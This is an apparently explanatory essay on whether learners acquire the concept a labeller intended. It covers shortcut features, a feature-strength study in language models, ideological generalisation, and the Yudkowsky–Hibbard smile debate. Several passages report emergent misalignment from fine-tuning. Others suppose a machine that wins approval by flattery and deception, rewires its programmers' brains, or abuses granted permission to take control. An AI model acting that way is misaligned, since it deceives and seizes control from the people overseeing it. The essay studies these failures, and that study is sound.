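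*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies further problems with the test. The test's score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The test also considers only a few of the labels a network could give. With all labels allowed, convolutional networks identified the shape in only 4% of the combined images and the texture in 21%. These problems make the 22% figure a poor measure of any texture preference in the older networks, though they don't rule one out.

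The wording of a prompt can also shift the balance between shape and texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures. When the prompt asked for the texture, the models named the texture more often, and their accuracy changed little. Neutral prompts mostly gave results similar to those from prompts that asked for the shape. The models evidently had access to both shape and texture information, and the prompt affected which they used.

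### Which of two features wins

In a complete spurious correlation, two features always appear together in the training data, so the labels fit both equally well, but the features later appear separately. A 2026 study of language models created many such cases in text and examined whether one can predict which feature a model will use.

One case paired language with code. Researchers trained a model on two of the four possible combinations and tested it on the other two.

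| | Contains computer code | Ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, label X | test |
| English | test | training, label Y |

A model that has learned to recognise Spanish will label Spanish prose X and English code Y, while one that has learned to recognise code will do the opposite. The fine-tuned model classified them by language.

The study used 37 features, including a formal style, writing in capitals, false claims, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistake instead of correcting it). Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 allowed all four combinations. The researchers trained on each of these in both possible arrangements, which made 1,326 contests. One language model wrote most of the passages and another checked them. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics so that the label could not be inferred from the topic. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language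 model.

Researchers compared two ways of making a classifier. They either fine-tuned the whole model or left it unchanged and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers its units produce).

The study measured each result in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the classifier gives to an answer. A probability of 50% gives 0, and 99% gives about 4.6. For each new case, the study took the log-odds of the answer that follows the language, which is X for Spanish prose and Y for English code. The average of the two measures how strongly the classifier favored language over code, and a negative average means it favored code.

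They then gave each feature a single number, its feature strength, such that

margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

The formula works like chess ratings. If language beats code by 6 and code beats hedging by 3, it predicts that language will beat hedging by 9, even if nobody has trained a model on that pair. To test it, the researchers left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from all the other pairs, and predicted the missing result. The predictions explained 74% of the variation in the margins for fine-tuning and 85% for probes. They were right about the winner in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

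If A beat B and B beat C, then A also beat C in 98.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probes. Preferences could instead have gone in circles, with language beating code, code beating hedging, and hedging beating language.

The strongest features included the language a passage was written in and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, both of which are obvious throughout the text. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. One fine-tuned classifier had learned from emotional passages that contained lies and unemotional passages that were true. The researchers then gave it an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that underground engines installed by "Emperor Neptune VII" cause the tides. The classifier grouped it with the unemotional, true passages at 5.6 log-odds, or about 270 to 1, so its confidence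 would not have warned someone who wanted a lie detector.

#### Why one number is nearly enough

For probes, a short calculation explains most of the pattern. Average the activations over a passage and treat the result as an arrow. Let **a** be the change in this arrow from English to Spanish, and **b** the change from prose to code. If the two effects simply add up, the Spanish code passages have an average of (**a** + **b**)/2 relative to the midpoint, and the English prose passages have the opposite. The probe therefore scores passages along the direction **a** + **b**. Spanish prose is at (**a** − **b**)/2, and its score is

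½(**a** − **b**)·(**a** + **b**) = ½(|**a**|² − |**b**|²).

The terms that involve both features cancel, so each feature's strength is proportional to the squared length of its own arrow. The score is positive, which means label X, whenever changing the language moves the activations further than changing from prose to code does. The formula does not depend on which feature the labeller had in mind.

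Fine-tuning is harder to explain, and its ranking of features only partly matches the probes' ranking. For example, a planted word or a random string of characters was often much stronger in fine-tuning than its effect on the activations would suggest.

#### Where the ranking fails

For some pairs of features, the one the fine-tuned model learned depended on how the two were combined. When confident, happy passages had one label and hedged, sad passages the other, the model learned mood. It learned confidence instead when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy. A fixed strength for each feature cannot produce this reversal. Such reversals happened mostly with features that were already related inside the model, and the researchers could not find a reliable explanation for them.

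Chance affected the result when two features had similar strengths. In about 40% of these fine-tuning runs, the model gave the same answer to almost every passage and used neither feature. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the model used.

#### Naming the intended feature

Some prompts also told the model which feature to use, for example to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. In fine-tuning, this moved the model towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where it had favored a different feature. The shift was not always large enough to make the model favor the named feature, and for some very strong features, naming them moved the model away from them. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, naming worked even for harder features such as lying. Naming a feature had almost no effect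 on probes that averaged over the passage, so the instruction changed the model's answer without much change in how it represented the text.

Adding examples also helped. When the researchers added a third combination, out of four, to the training data and labelled it by the weaker, intended feature, the model shifted towards that feature for nearly every pair. It then classified the remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases. It failed mostly when the unintended feature was much stronger, and many of the failures involved lying and similar features. A neural network can therefore keep relying on a strong unintended feature despite counterexamples, whereas one labelled mannequin was enough for the "and" rules in the small table of smiles.

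The ranking was broadly similar in other language models, particularly for probes. It also held in a test with reward models, which learn to score answers so that another model can train on the scores. Reward models are closer than classifiers to Hibbard's plan for a learned reward. With six correlated features instead of two, however, the pattern held only partly.

People designed the experiments, but AI tools carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, though they give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. The general result, that some features reliably beat others, seems solid enough to use, but the exact strengths and the explanations for individual pairs deserve less trust.

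### From narrow examples to a broad character

The features in those contests were all present in the training passages, but fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects its examples never mention. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) call one form of this "ideological generalisation" in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned three versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 200 economics questions, using right-leaning answers for one version, left-leaning answers for another and balanced answers for the third. All the answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose.

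The right-leaning examples are all about economics, so they fit both "give right-leaning answers about economics" and "give right-leaning answers about everything". To see which rule the models had learned, the researchers asked them about other subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and medicine. Another language model scored the political lean of each answer, and the researchers subtracted the original model's average score from each new model's. Averaged across the subjects outside economics, the right-leaning model moved 0.19 to the right and the left-leaning model 0.17 to the left. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely shifted.

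The researchers asked each model eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", twenty times each. The original model and the balanced version gave no extreme answers, but 28% of the right-leaning version's answers were extreme. A model fine-tuned on 100 conversations about music, with answers in the voice of a conservative country-music fan, gave extreme answers 51% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only eight questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 28% is 7% to 48%.

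When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning economics answers from an academic tone into an assistant's usual friendly style, without changing the content, the share of extreme answers fell from 28% to 2%. The academic tone was probably part of what the model had extended to new subjects. Someone checking only whether the economics was correct would have approved both versions.

The researchers compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, in which the original model reads a few examples (here, five) before answering. On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects it usually moved the answers in the same direction but much less, and for the right-leaning examples it often hardly moved them. Prompting therefore takes little compute and gives an early indication of what fine-tuning will do, but it can miss large effects.

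Training data that was more ordinary had similar effects. Fifty questions and answers about workplace policy, written like a consultant's advice on diversity and inclusion, moved the model 0.15 to the left. Adding an equal amount of general assistant data roughly halved the shift in the left-leaning economics version and reduced the shift in the right-leaning version even more. Gemma-3, an open model from Google, showed the same effect, but smaller.

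The evidence has limits, since the researchers chose the test subjects by hand and the model that judged most of the answers may have its own political lean. But a multiple-choice version without a judge showed the same pattern, so the judge probably didn't create the effect.

In an earlier and more alarming example, described by Graham and colleagues, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on computer code with security holes. The models became broadly misaligned, behaving in harmful or unwanted ways on tasks unrelated to code. Other groups have reproduced this effect, known as emergent misalignment, with other models and training data, including bad medical advice. Soligo and colleagues later found that a broad change of character is easier for a model to learn than a narrow one.

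In that result, simplicity means something different from what it meant in the experiment with digits and vehicles. A language model has already learned from a large amount of text by many kinds of people. If it already represents a conservative economist or a careless programmer, shifting towards that character in general may take less training than learning a rule limited to one subject. Simplicity for such a model depends on its earlier training, so the new examples alone are not enough to determine it.

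### What a smile classifier would probably do

None of these experiments tested a molecular smiley, so any prediction about one is an analogy. Yudkowsky's two lists of training examples pose different problems. The negative examples in his 2006 email included no people, so "human" and "curved mouth" both fit every label, a complete spurious correlation like those in the language experiments. If "human" were the stronger feature, the network would reject the molecular smiley, as most people want, but it would also accept every human frown.

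The 2008 list includes frowning people, so "human" alone no longer fits the labels. The network could still learn either the curve of the mouth or that curve on a human face. Smiling people, frowning people and cars are three of the four combinations of "human" and "curved mouth", and their labels match the mouth. The molecular smiley belongs to the fourth combination. The closest experiment in the feature-strength study added a third combination to the training data. Even when the labels matched the weaker feature, the models usually classified the fourth combination by that feature too, which here would mean accepting the smiley. Simplicity bias also favors using the mouth alone. If a network can ignore a truck that predicts the class perfectly, it can probably ignore humanness, which adds no information beyond the mouth on these examples. This is a reason to expect a small network trained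 from scratch to accept the smiley.

The expectation is weak, however, because "curved mouth" is a human description, and the network may use other features. Smiles in photographs also come with visible teeth, raised cheeks and creases around the eyes. A network that relied on these might correctly reject a plain arc and two dots without having learned anything about the difference between a person and a picture.

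A model with broad earlier training is even harder to predict. It has probably seen many cartoons and emoji captioned as smiling faces, which could make it treat the molecular smiley as more like the photographs, but it may also already distinguish drawings from people. Given the results on naming, asking it for "a living person who is smiling" would probably help, though the labeller would have to think of that distinction first. Asking only for "a smile" might not help, since people use that word for drawings too.

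Broad generalisation could also help the labeller. If a language model can pick up a political character from answers about taxes, it might also learn the outlook of an ordinary person from a set of smile labels, and such a person would never count a molecular smiley as a smile. That would give some support to Hibbard's confidence that a machine could learn human classifications. But the same process gave the economics models opinions that nobody had asked for, and no one has shown that models reliably learn the concept a labeller intended this way.

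A direct test would need few resources. Researchers could train several networks on photographs of smiles and frowns, vary the starting values and the earlier training, and then show them pictures of microscopic smileys. The results might not hold for other networks or photographs.

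## What the labeller means by a smile

A network can learn the concept its labeller intended only if the labeller had one in mind and enough of it affected the labels. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that ordinary labels convey too little of the intended concept.

### Labels as a shadow

Yudkowsky compares training labels to a shadow. A person who labels a photograph as a smile uses intelligence, preferences and some idea of what the label is for, but the learner receives only the label. Many different concepts can produce the same labels, just as different objects can cast the same shadow. The picture doesn't help either, because none of its pixels records whether it is a positive example.

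A learner cannot infer a consideration from the labels if it never changed any of them. Someone labelling photographs of people, boats and cars never has to decide whether a smile needs a living person, so the labels don't show how they would decide.

A label can omit the labeller's purpose. Someone searching an art collection wants the Mona Lisa to count as a smile, while someone building a recogniser of happiness may want to exclude her. Her being only paint can't be the whole reason, since the training photographs are only ink or pixels and they count. The labeller treats a photograph as a record of a person who smiled, and a molecular smiley is not a record of anyone. The label "smile" doesn't convey this difference to the learner.

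Yudkowsky's other test case, the realistic miniature sculpture of a face, is harder than the smiley. A recogniser that relied on facial details such as teeth and raised cheeks would probably accept it, and a person who saw only a close-up photograph might too. People reject the sculpture because of facts that the picture need not show, namely that it is tiny and lifeless and that a machine might make trillions of them.

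His last case, about life and death, is that of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage who could breathe but depended on a feeding tube. *A matter of life and death* (2005) recounts that her doctors removed the tube at the request of her husband, who said he was carrying out her wishes. She died thirteen days later, on 31 March 2005, and some people regarded her death as murder.

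Yudkowsky imagines training a machine on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece and then asking it whether Terri Schiavo is alive. Nobody in ancient Greece survived for long with a brain as badly damaged as hers, so whoever labelled the pictures never had to decide whether a breathing body was enough to count as alive. He concludes that no number of these pictures would contain the answer.

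The disagreement about Schiavo supports him. Robert P. George, in *Terri Schiavo*, says the crucial division is between people who hold that every human life has equal worth, whatever the person's infirmity or dependence, and people who distinguish "mere biological human life" from the life of a person. Both groups would label the Greek pictures the same way but disagree about Schiavo's feeding tube. A learner could not infer from the pictures and labels alone which group had trained it.

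The argument is only about learning from labels, and it seems correct for that case. A learner that had also read what the two groups wrote could predict their answers fairly well, but most of its information would come from the reading.

### Unnatural categories

Yudkowsky explains in a companion post, *Unnatural Categories*, why some concepts are especially hard to convey through examples. He starts with poisons such as hemlock and cyanide, which share no visible feature that separates them from carrots and water. People classify them by what they do to a human body. Poison is still a fairly ordinary category, because an experiment can settle whether a substance is fatal.

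He then imagines one poison that destroys a kidney and another that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing with hospital care. Most people would call the kidney poison dangerous and the brain poison fatal, though each destroys an organ. They make this distinction because they care much more about the brain, not because they need it to predict what either poison will do. If the damage to the brain is severe but incomplete, as it was for Schiavo, no experiment can show whether the poison was fatal until people agree which facts matter morally.

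Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural when its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. His clearest example is "true happiness". Whether a person whose pleasure centre is permanently stimulated by electrodes is truly happy depends largely on whether one thinks that kind of pleasure is good. "Smile" is a much plainer word, but it becomes an unnatural category when someone uses it, as Hibbard's critics imagine, to describe what a powerful machine should produce.

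What counts as a paperclip depends on how the concept is used. People who find a strange object that might be a paperclip can test whether it holds papers together. But suppose somebody valued paperclips for their own sake and trained a machine to recognise them, with staples and gluesticks as negative examples. Suppose also that the machine could later make paperclips of molecular size, which its trainer never thought about. Testing whether they hold papers together wouldn't settle whether they count, because the trainer didn't want paperclips for that purpose. Whether they count depends on what the trainer values, which the machine can't discover by experiment.

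In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that Hibbard underestimates the complexity of a concept that people form for the sake of its value. We weigh values without noticing, so Hibbard feels that a molecular smiley is simply not a smile. People also don't think of every borderline case in advance, so they haven't encountered some of the considerations that would change their minds.

Yudkowsky's attempt to define poison illustrates this difficulty. He notices that a ton of carrots dropped on someone's head is also fatal, so he limits the definition to deaths from disrupted metabolism, after doses too small to cause mechanical damage, at room temperature and low velocity. A reader replied that water still seemed to qualify, since too much of it can kill. Another reader explained that such gaps rarely cause trouble in conversation, because two people can draw a boundary differently and still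 understand each other as long as both boundaries include the same things in their surroundings. But someone who communicates a goal also has to convey the grey areas.

A later post, *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, criticises using preferences to draw category boundaries. It distinguishes caring about how well a model predicts particular data from caring about features of the model itself. On this view, Hibbard could let "smile" describe a shape, include the Mona Lisa and perhaps the molecular smiley, and say separately which smiles he wants. That would be clearer than defining the word by his wishes. But he would still have to teach the machine which smiles he wants, and labelling examples as "wanted" would leave the same gaps.

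### Whether the labeller already has an answer

The definition of the intended concept includes cases the labeller has not yet considered, so it assumes there is something the labeller would say about them.

Yudkowsky writes that people who see a molecular smiley know at once that they don't want it to count as a smile. With molecular paperclips, he thinks the trainer would have "agonized for a while", as people did over the Schiavo case, before deciding against them. He also writes that people draw and redraw boundaries through moral argument, and that when the boundary is around something they value for its own sake, the argument clarifies their values and thereby changes them. If he is right, the labeller sometimes forms an intention about a case only when they meet it.

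This does not matter much for the molecular smiley. Nearly everyone would refuse to have the galaxy filled with smileys, whenever they were asked and whatever they had just read. This stable disposition is enough to make a learner wrong, even if the labeller has never thought about the question. Similarly, few people have considered whether a bucket of gravel is a smile, but they would not have to invent an answer if asked.

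The labeller's answer is less secure in other cases, such as a lifelike robot that reports being happy or a person who smiles all day in a drug-induced dream. The labeller might say yes or no depending on which argument they heard first. If so, no single rule exists that they would endorse, and neither more photographs nor a better learner could find one. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if people can't answer the new moral questions technology raises, their morality was already undermined before technology raised them. A machine that met such a case could still make a serious mistake by acting as though the labeller had settled it.

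### How people learn words from a few examples

Children face much the same problem as the smile classifier. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a child who hears an adult say "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs past. The word could mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, all animals, Max alone, spotted things, running things or the front half of a dog. As in Goodman's riddle, it could even mean dogs first seen before next Monday and cats first seen later. Yet children of two or three often learn roughly what such a word covers from a few examples, without anyone telling them what it does not cover.

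Part of the explanation is that children don't consider every possible meaning. They tend to assume that a new noun refers to a whole object and to a kind of thing, which rules out meanings such as "the front half of a dog" and "all running things". They also use contrast. In an experiment by Carey and Bartlett, there was a blue tray and an olive green one, and an adult asked children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many children worked out that "chromium" meant the green colour, and about half remembered the word five weeks later.

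Some of these habits would not lead a learner to reject the molecular smiley. Two-year-olds in another experiment extended new names to objects of the same shape and paid less attention to size, texture and colour. A child who treated "smile" this way might well accept a microscopic one. The comparison is loose because "smile" isn't the name of an object, but it suggests that adults reject the smiley for reasons beyond the habits that help people learn nouns.

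Children seem to acquire at least some of these habits from experience. In a study by Smith and colleagues, seventeen-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for categories defined by shape, and then classified new objects by shape too. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, looked for a similar effect in small language models trained on sentences about invented objects. The models got every question about familiar nouns right and scored 50–52% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. However, the questions about new nouns offered two shapes for a word the model had never seen in training. Unless the question also supplied an example, no learner could have known which shape was correct, so the result is weak evidence that the models lacked the habit.

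### The size principle

Even after discarding strange meanings, a child who has met only Max doesn't know whether "dog" means Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Xu and Tenenbaum's answer uses Bayes' rule and adds an assumption missing from the earlier calculation about "curved mouth". The learner assumes that somebody picked the positive examples at random from the things the word covers.

If a concept has |h| members, the chance of picking any particular one is 1/|h|, and the chance of picking a particular series of n examples is 1/|h|^n. For a broad concept with k times as many members as a narrow one, the likelihood ratio is therefore

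P(examples | narrow) / P(examples | broad) = k^n.

This is the size principle, which *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019) attributes to Tenenbaum and Griffiths. Suppose there are ten dogs for every Dalmatian. If a teacher gives three Dalmatians as examples of a "fep", the examples favour "Dalmatian" over "dog" by 10^3, or 1,000 to 1, because three Dalmatians in a row would be an unlikely coincidence if "fep" meant any dog. A learner who began with odds of 50 to 1 against the narrow meaning would end with odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

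People do make this inference, though psychologists disagree about when. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) found that participants shown several Dalmatians inferred a narrow meaning only if they saw them all at once, even with six examples instead of three. They attributed the effect to attention, memory and visual comparison. Lewis and Frank (2018) concluded that timing made little difference, but that the order of the trials, which the earlier experiments had also changed, did matter.

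The principle seems to solve the problem of the smile. In the earlier calculation, "curved mouth" started out four times as likely as "curved mouth and human", and photographs of people did not change those odds. If things with curved mouths are ten times as common as smiling humans, three randomly chosen smiles would shift the odds to 250 to 1 in favour of the human rule.

But a rule's size should count only the members that could have appeared among the examples. The rule "smiling human or molecular smiley" might cover vastly more possible objects than "smiling human", but nobody could have photographed a molecular smiley, because none existed. The two rules therefore have exactly the same members among things that could have been in the photographs, so k is 1, and k^n stays 1 however many photographs there are.

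The size principle can help indirectly, because people can also photograph the curved mouths of dolls, statues and cartoons. Suppose one in ten of the curved mouths a photographer might have picked did not belong to a person. Fifty random positive examples, all of people, would then favour the human rule over "curved mouth" by (1/0.9)^50, or about 190 to 1, and the human rule also excludes molecular smileys. This works only if the photographer would have included dolls if they counted as positive examples. Someone who set out to photograph people would have left them out either way. The examples also don't distinguish the human rule from one that adds molecular smileys to it, so the learner still needs a bias against the addition. Ordinary classifier training doesn't use the size principle, because it fits labels to pictures without modelling how the pictures were chosen.

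People notice this kind of restriction. In the first of Hayes and colleagues' four experiments, a hundred students imagined being scientists on an unexplored island. They saw twenty small birds, all with "plaxium blood". Some students learned there had been time to sample only small birds, while others learned that the sample contained only animals that had passed a screening test for plaxium blood. They then judged whether a sparrow, a pigeon, an owl, an ostrich, a mouse and a lizard also had plaxium blood. Those who knew about the screening test extended the property less widely. If mice had plaxium blood, some should have passed the test, but a sample limited to small birds could never have included a mouse.

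The other three experiments found the same difference. *Changing your mind about the data* (Hayes, Pham and colleagues, 2024) found that people can also correct themselves afterwards, when they are told that the first explanation of the sample was wrong and given the other one. Most photographs of smiles resemble the sample of small birds in that the camera limited what could appear, so a careful reasoner would not treat the absence of molecular smileys as a sign that they don't count as smiles.

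A teacher can include a warning example only after thinking of the case, and Yudkowsky's labeller never thought of molecular smileys. A learner therefore can't count on even a helpful teacher to have mentioned them, although adults draw stronger conclusions from examples when they think someone knowledgeable and helpful chose the examples.

### What a smile says about happiness

Hibbard wanted his machine to recognise happiness and meant smiles to be evidence of it. A labeller with this aim has to decide whether "positive" means that a person's mouth turns up, that the person looks happy, or that the person is happy. Many photographs would get the same label under all three rules, but a polite smile would not.

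In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) challenge the common assumption that a person's feelings can be easily read from the face. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* quotes their conclusion that it "is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile". People also smile when they are embarrassed, distressed or in pain.

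Researchers disagree about how reliably smiles and happiness occur together. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined earlier studies of whether six emotions occur with their predicted facial expressions. For complete expressions, the average effect size was only 0.13, although this figure covers anger, fear and other emotions as well as happiness. A published reply, *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. It argues that the effects are large compared with most in social psychology, and that Durán and Fernández-Dols weakened their case on happiness by leaving studies of amusement out of the main analysis. Both sides could be partly right, because an association can be strong by the standards of psychology and still be too weak for a machine to treat every smile as proof of happiness.

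Smiles also don't mark some forms of happiness very well. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 young Dutch speakers to describe, alone in front of a camera, times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. The participants then picked the few seconds when they thought they had expressed each emotion most intensely. Smiling was a distinctive feature of eight emotions, including elation and positive surprise. Nine others had different features, such as a turn of the head for interest and a raised chin for determination, and five had no specific facial movement. The analysis adjusted for how common each movement was overall, so people may have smiled during many of the other emotions too. Still, the results suggest that a recogniser that detects only smiles would have trouble telling most of these emotions apart and might miss some altogether.

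Labelling the face instead of the feeling avoids part of this difficulty. Manokara and colleagues used the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers the visible movements of the facial muscles. Pulling up the corners of the lips is number 12. Software coded the 3,541 clips, and a certified coder checked 264 of them by hand without knowing which emotion each clip showed. The check took about 200 hours, or 45 minutes for a clip of two to five seconds. It was worthwhile because such software can miss small movements and mistake shadows for muscles.

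This definition of a smile seems to exclude the molecular smiley, which has no muscles. But a coder who works from pictures infers muscle activity from how the face looks, and would probably give a convincing sculpture the same code as a person. The labels therefore don't show whether a face meets the muscular part of the definition.

Labellers who judge happiness directly make other mistakes. *The role of emotion-related individual differences in enjoyment and masking smile judgment* reports that people can generally tell smiles of enjoyment from other smiles, but have difficulty identifying the fear, anger, sadness or disgust that a smile masks. Agreement between labellers is therefore a limited check, since several people may all mistake the same masking smile for a happy one. Drawn faces can be ambiguous too. *Implications for Emotion* compared emoji on Apple, Google and Samsung devices,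 and found that people saw only three of the faces as happy on all three brands.

Labelling the photographs by asking the people in them how they felt would come closer to what Hibbard wanted. Some smiling faces would be negative examples, and some unsmiling faces would be positive. Such labels would reward the learner for using features beyond the mouth, but they would still come only from people who could answer the question. The learner would receive only the photographs and labels, with no indication that the labels were answers to a question.

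## Whether a more capable learner would draw the boundary where people do

A learner that receives only photographs and labels has little chance of working out why somebody wanted the photographs sorted. A superintelligence could also read what people have written about smiles and happiness, and could presumably guess what the labeller wanted. Perhaps, then, only weak learners would mistake a molecular smiley for a smile. Hibbard thought so, and several people have since defended versions of his view, some with better arguments than his.

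These arguments are easier to judge if we separate three claims. A system may represent the intended concept, meaning that something inside it separates cases the way the labeller would. It may report the concept, by giving the labeller's answer when asked. And the concept may guide its behaviour, so that it acts on the labeller's idea of a smile rather than another. Some of these claims can be true without the others, as is also the case with people. For example, a salesman may understand what a customer needs, describe it accurately if she asks, and still sell her something else.

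### Accuracy needs an answer key

Hibbard objected, as Yudkowsky quotes him, that a superintelligence's recognition of human expressions would "exceed the recognition accuracy of current humans". In his published reply, Hibbard added that even simple networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human faces, and that face-recognition systems were already good at identifying particular people in surveillance video.

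Accuracy is the share of answers that match an answer key. In the surveillance case the key is a matter of fact, since the man in the video either is or isn't the suspect, but for the molecular smiley the key is whatever the labeller wants. A recogniser that perfectly matches the key of someone studying happiness will make mistakes when judged by the key of someone searching an art collection. So "more accurate than a human" has no definite meaning here until somebody chooses a key, and the original problem is how to choose one for cases that nobody has thought of.

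Yudkowsky made this point in an email to Hibbard on 12 June 2006 by reversing the tank story. Suppose the army had wanted to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, and the network had learned to detect tanks. Someone could then complain that a really smart machine would never be stupid enough to miss the weather. This complaint is as natural as the usual one, and the photographs and labels are the same in both versions.

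In the same email he claimed that even a planet-sized network would have learned the wrong lesson from the army's photographs. The argument doesn't quite support this. A planet-sized network might have a different inductive bias from a small one, and might happen to learn to detect tanks. But its size can't add information about which distinction the army wanted it to learn.

Hibbard argues that it is contradictory to suppose a machine could control the galaxy yet be so bad at recognising faces. His objection assumes that a machine with one of these abilities would also have the other. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) disputes this, arguing that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to people, and that such failures alone don't show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. If so, a machine could control the galaxy and still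 be bad at recognising faces. But Yudkowsky doesn't need this defence, because the machine he describes can easily tell a smiley from a face.

Hibbard's argument from human consensus was better. He wrote that people constantly depend on classifying things alike, and do it well enough to understand each other. He granted that some cases would be ambiguous and that people would have minor disagreements. Rewarding the machine for agreeing with people supplies the missing standard for correct answers and a way to apply it to new cases, so it improves on giving the machine more photographs. A machine trained this way would probably represent the consensus and report it.

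It is less clear whether the consensus would steer the machine. In Hibbard's 2004 proposal, people's agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness, and happiness would reinforce its behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might then fill space with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!". The machine also has to learn the concept of agreement from examples, and none of them includes a molecular speaker. Hibbard could answer that people agree unanimously that a speaker isn't a person agreeing. That is true, but the machine would then have to learn and care about that judgement too. This regress may still end well, but intelligence alone gives no reason to expect that.

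### Legg on deep abstractions

Shane Legg, who worked on formal definitions of intelligence and later co-founded DeepMind, put the objection more carefully in a comment under *Magical Categories*. He agreed that happy faces were a bad goal, "too shallow to reflect the underlying intent". But he thought the ability to form reliable deep abstractions was a key to intelligence, perhaps the key, so a superintelligent machine must have very good ones. In his view, such a machine could still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but it would not do so because it had confused smiling faces with happy people.

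Legg had a particular definition in mind, the universal intelligence measure that he developed with Marcus Hutter. It scores an agent π by adding up how well it does in every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An agent gets a high score only if it does well in many environments, which it can't do without finding the regularities in each.

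The formula also explains why Legg allowed for a machine that makes faces on purpose. Each environment comes with its own reward, and in some environments the reward counts smiling faces. An agent there that confused smiling faces with happy people would waste effort on people's health and friendships, and it would score worse than one that kept the two apart and made faces. High intelligence in this sense therefore implies that the agent can represent the difference between faces and happiness, but not that it will pursue one rather than the other.

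Yudkowsky replied to Legg in the same discussion, repeating that the issue was classification. He gave a harder example than the smiley, the smile of someone who has had half their face burned off. A superintelligence would recognize this as an unusual case, but that wouldn't tell it whether the case counts as a smile. Most people would say it does. So being unlike the training examples isn't enough to disqualify the molecular smiley.

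He also denied that any example has a single correct deep abstraction. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource, and each description is useful for some purpose. A learner with excellent abstractions would have all of these, so it would still have to work out which one the label referred to. Finally, he noted that Legg's point counted against Hibbard. If smiling faces reinforce the machine's behaviour and it never confuses them with happiness, it will keep pursuing the faces.

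Yudkowsky also questioned whether the machine would even represent what people mean by good. An unfriendly machine that wasn't yet strong enough to ignore people would need to predict what they approve of. But the natural category for that prediction includes bribes, flattery and deception, since these also win approval. It differs from what people would want if they knew all the facts and had a long time to reflect. They will never be in that position before the machine acts, so a machine that only manipulates them doesn't need to work out what they would want then.

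This is a good argument about a machine that studies people only to manage them. It applies poorly to a system that learns from much of what people have written. People write a great deal about what they would want on reflection, so that idea helps somewhat in predicting their writing. This doesn't settle how much of the idea the system would learn.

### Anthropomorphic optimism

Yudkowsky attributed Hibbard's confidence to what he called anthropomorphic optimism. A person who uses the word "smile" to describe what a superintelligence should produce rejects stretching it to cover molecular smileys because that outcome ranks so low in his own preferences. But he doesn't notice himself consulting his preferences, so the extension seems inherently stupid, and he expects any intelligent mind to see that.

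The diagnosis is plausible, and it explains why people so often call the example "stupid". One reader accepted Yudkowsky's general point but called the smiley-tiled universe one of the stupidest examples he could have chosen. The reader preferred, as an example, a machine that makes everyone deeply content by putting a drug in the water supply.

The charge of anthropomorphic optimism has limited force as an argument. Someone can believe a true thing for a bad reason, so explaining why Hibbard found his conclusion obvious doesn't show that it is false. The charge also doesn't address his consensus argument, which gave a mechanism by which the machine would acquire human classifications, namely reward for agreeing with people. It is strongest against the unsupported claim that no superintelligence would make such a silly mistake.

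### The machine that understands the complaint

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sided with Hibbard and named the galaxy-tiling machine the "Smiley Tiling Berserker". He asked how an AI could be unstoppable yet have motivation code so crude that it treats smiley faces as evidence of human happiness. He suggested adding checking code to compare the machine's motivation with what its programmers said they intended.

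In 2011, Yudkowsky had already considered having the machine check with its programmers before acting. He thought it an extremely good idea, but warned that if the machine aimed to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code, the best way might be to rewire their brains. Loosemore found this reply odd, because a machine that had to check with its programmers before acting would have to ask them before rewiring their brains.

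Loosemore is right that a rule to ask first is different from an instruction to maximise approval, and that the warning about rewired brains applies only to the instruction. But a machine that follows this rule could request permission to build nanomachines that will make people happier, receive it, and then use the nanomachines to take control of whoever gives permission. To rule this out, the programmers need to convey what counts as an honest request and a free answer, and those concepts also have borderline cases.

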